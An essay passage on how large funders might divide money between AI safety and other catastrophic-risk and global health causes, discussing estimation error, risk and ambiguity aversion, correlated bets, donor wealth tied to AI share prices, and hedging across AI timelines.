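Errors large enough to matter are quite likely. In 2025 Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each estimated the cost-effectiveness of some of the same global health grants. Coefficient Giving reports that, for grants it had made, its estimates were about three times as high as GiveWell's. The two organisations have worked closely for years, and the results of health programmes are much easier to measure than a reduction in the chance of catastrophe. If a funder's estimate of AI's k is three times too high, at 12.3 instead of 4.1, AI's ideal share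 is 67% instead of 86%.

Coefficient Giving responded by weighting both sets of researchers equally. It was also slightly generous to GiveWell, because it suspected that its own staff were biased towards their work. It could do something similar for catastrophic risks by asking specialists outside its AI teams to estimate the value of AI grants and averaging the answers. That would be harder than in global health, because the two sides would have few measured results to discuss.

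### Risk aversion

Some donors don't want to be risk neutral, and some philosophers think they don't have to be. Buchak (2023), in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, considers what a donor should do if they are averse to risk or to ambiguity (not knowing the probabilities). Whether such a donor should spread money more widely depends on what they want to avoid.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* uses several theories, including one of Buchak's, to compare work on catastrophic risks with work on global health and animal welfare. Its catastrophic-risk projects include a more conservative one and a riskier one that might do more good but could easily achieve nothing or make things worse.

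Some people mainly want to avoid wasting their money. Given a choice between saving ten people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000, a risk-neutral person takes the chance if it is better than 1%. Rethink Priorities found that someone who insists on at least 3% wouldn't want to fund any of the catastrophic-risk projects it modelled, because each would probably make no difference. This aversion to waste is a reason to move money from catastrophic risks to bed nets or hen welfare, but not from AI to nuclear risk.

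Other donors mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world. They may value a donation that could help prevent a catastrophe, even if it will probably achieve nothing, so this kind of risk aversion can be a reason to fund longtermist work.

Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, affects the choice between catastrophic-risk projects more directly. When the benefits could last for at least 10,000 years, the riskier project was the best option in the study for a risk-neutral donor. For a donor with strong ambiguity aversion, it was worse than doing nothing, while the conservative project remained excellent.

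Some AI grants resemble the riskier project in Rethink Priorities' study, though the study didn't compare AI with biosecurity. Researchers who learn to make AI safer might also learn to make it more powerful, and people still disagree about whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did harm. Reusable respirators are much less likely to backfire. But research on dangerous pathogens can backfire too, and forecasting AI progress is probably less risky than building AI systems. An ambiguity-averse funder might therefore choose different AI grants without reducing AI's share. The study also covers small donations made at one time and leaves out diminishing returns, so it can't show how to divide a billion dollars.

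### Bets that fail together

Many AI grants depend on the same assumptions, for instance that advanced AI is likely to arrive within a few decades and that outside researchers can influence how companies build it. If one of those assumptions is wrong, much of the portfolio could fail at once, even if the grants go to different organisations and support different research.

Suppose a funder makes ten bets, each with a 10% chance of success. If the bets are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will succeed. If they all depend on the same assumption, and succeed or fail together, that chance is 10%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, so a strictly risk-neutral funder wouldn't care about the difference.

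Karnofsky gave a practical reason for spreading money across causes, which was that it helps a funder judge its own decisions. He thought Open Philanthropy's AI work would probably have no impact. A funder with only one such cause could make excellent decisions and never have a success, or make poor ones and get lucky. With ten very different causes, it could reasonably hope for a success or two, and having none would suggest that it was doing something wrong. He admitted that ten would still be a small number of bets, chosen by the same people with the same general approach.

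Working in several causes also keeps expertise available. If a funder closes its nuclear programme and later decides that nuclear war is the greatest danger, it will have to find new staff and rebuild its relationships, and the organisations it used to support may no longer exist. Even a modest budget can prevent this. The first dollars in an area may also do more good than usual, because they let a specialist find and fund the best projects.

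Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on each cause, with part-time help from one to three others, and usually expected returns to diminish rapidly beyond that. By that standard, a funder with about 70 people working on AI safety could easily spare one for food resilience. But if Muehlhauser is right about how much money a new AI grantmaker would move, sparing one as a hedge would cost much more than a salary, though most of the AI money would be delayed rather than lost.

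### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

The donors' investments create another risk that all their causes share. Coefficient Giving says that much of the money it expects in future depends on unnamed "extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), an essay by someone who runs a global health fund, argues that this clearly means wealth from AI. It also points out that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, the two largest organisations in effective altruism, now depend on the same volatile source of money.

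For AI safety, this link can be helpful. If AI advances quickly, AI companies will probably become more valuable, and donors will have more to give just as the danger grows. If progress stalls, there will be less money but also less urgency. (The link isn't perfect. Share prices could collapse because AI companies are competing too hard to make a profit, even while their models keep getting more dangerous.)

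The link between AI share prices and what a donor can give is bad for other causes. Suppose a donor can give $200 million a year while AI shares are high and $50 million a year after a crash, and always gives 10% to nuclear policy. After a crash, the donor's funding for nuclear groups will fall from $20 million a year to $5 million, even though a fall in AI share prices doesn't make nuclear war less likely. The groups will have to lay off people who took years to train.

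If the donor expects good and bad years to be equally common, it could instead promise nuclear groups $12.5 million every year and let its AI budget rise and fall. The groups would get the same amount on average, with much less risk of losing staff. This would reduce AI's share in bad years and increase it in good ones. Multi-year grants made while share prices are high would have a similar effect.

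Donors could also sell some of their AI shares and buy other assets. That would protect funding for nuclear and biosecurity work if AI shares crashed, but would leave less money for AI safety if AI advanced very quickly. Donors who also want to protect other causes therefore have a good reason to sell some shares, though a donor who cares only about AI might reasonably keep them.

### Hedging within AI

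Funders can also spread money more widely within AI. MacAskill argues that effective altruists should work on many neglected problems that advanced AI could create or make worse, such as a small group using AI to seize power, AI systems that manipulate people's beliefs, and the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration. He would like about 15% of people in the movement to work mainly on causes outside its traditional ones for now, and 30% or more later.

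Following MacAskill's advice would protect funders against one kind of mistake. If researchers find AI fairly easy to control, work on preventing AI-assisted coups could still be very valuable. But much of this work would count as making AI well governed, so funders could follow his advice without reducing AI's share. The new areas also have few organisations or training programmes, so they could not yet use hundreds of millions of dollars well. MacAskill compares them to AI safety and biosecurity in about 2014.

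Coefficient Giving also says that it hedges between possible arrival dates for transformative AI by organising most of its AI teams around subjects, such as technical research or policy. Its short-timelines team, led by Claire Zabel, works alongside them. Berger writes in his March 2026 letter that the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well and supports work that seems useful in many futures.

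The best grants can differ greatly depending on when AI becomes transformative. If that is three years away, a funder might pay for more computing power at an existing research group or for tests of the newest models. If it is 15 years away, the funder can help universities train researchers, who may need five years to finish a doctorate and several more to lead a team.

A funder that thinks both dates are equally likely still has reason to spend more on urgent work at first. If AI doesn't arrive within three years, it can move its later budgets to slower projects, but if it spends mostly on slow projects and AI does arrive by then, it can no longer fund the urgent work. However, a funder that repeats this reasoning every year could keep postponing the slow projects until too little time is left for them. Giving long-term work its own protected budget would avoid that.

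MacAskill thinks there is a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI won't arrive within ten years, even after companies have increased their spending on it as much as they can. Progress would then probably slow, and the chance of reaching such AI in any later year would fall. He wants effective altruism to be able to cope with this, and treats his own focus on AI as a plan for the next five years. Funding work for both early and late arrival helps if AI is slow to come, but not if it is much less dangerous than funders think. Most of that work would then have been unnecessary, whereas a stock of respirators would still protect people in a pandemic.
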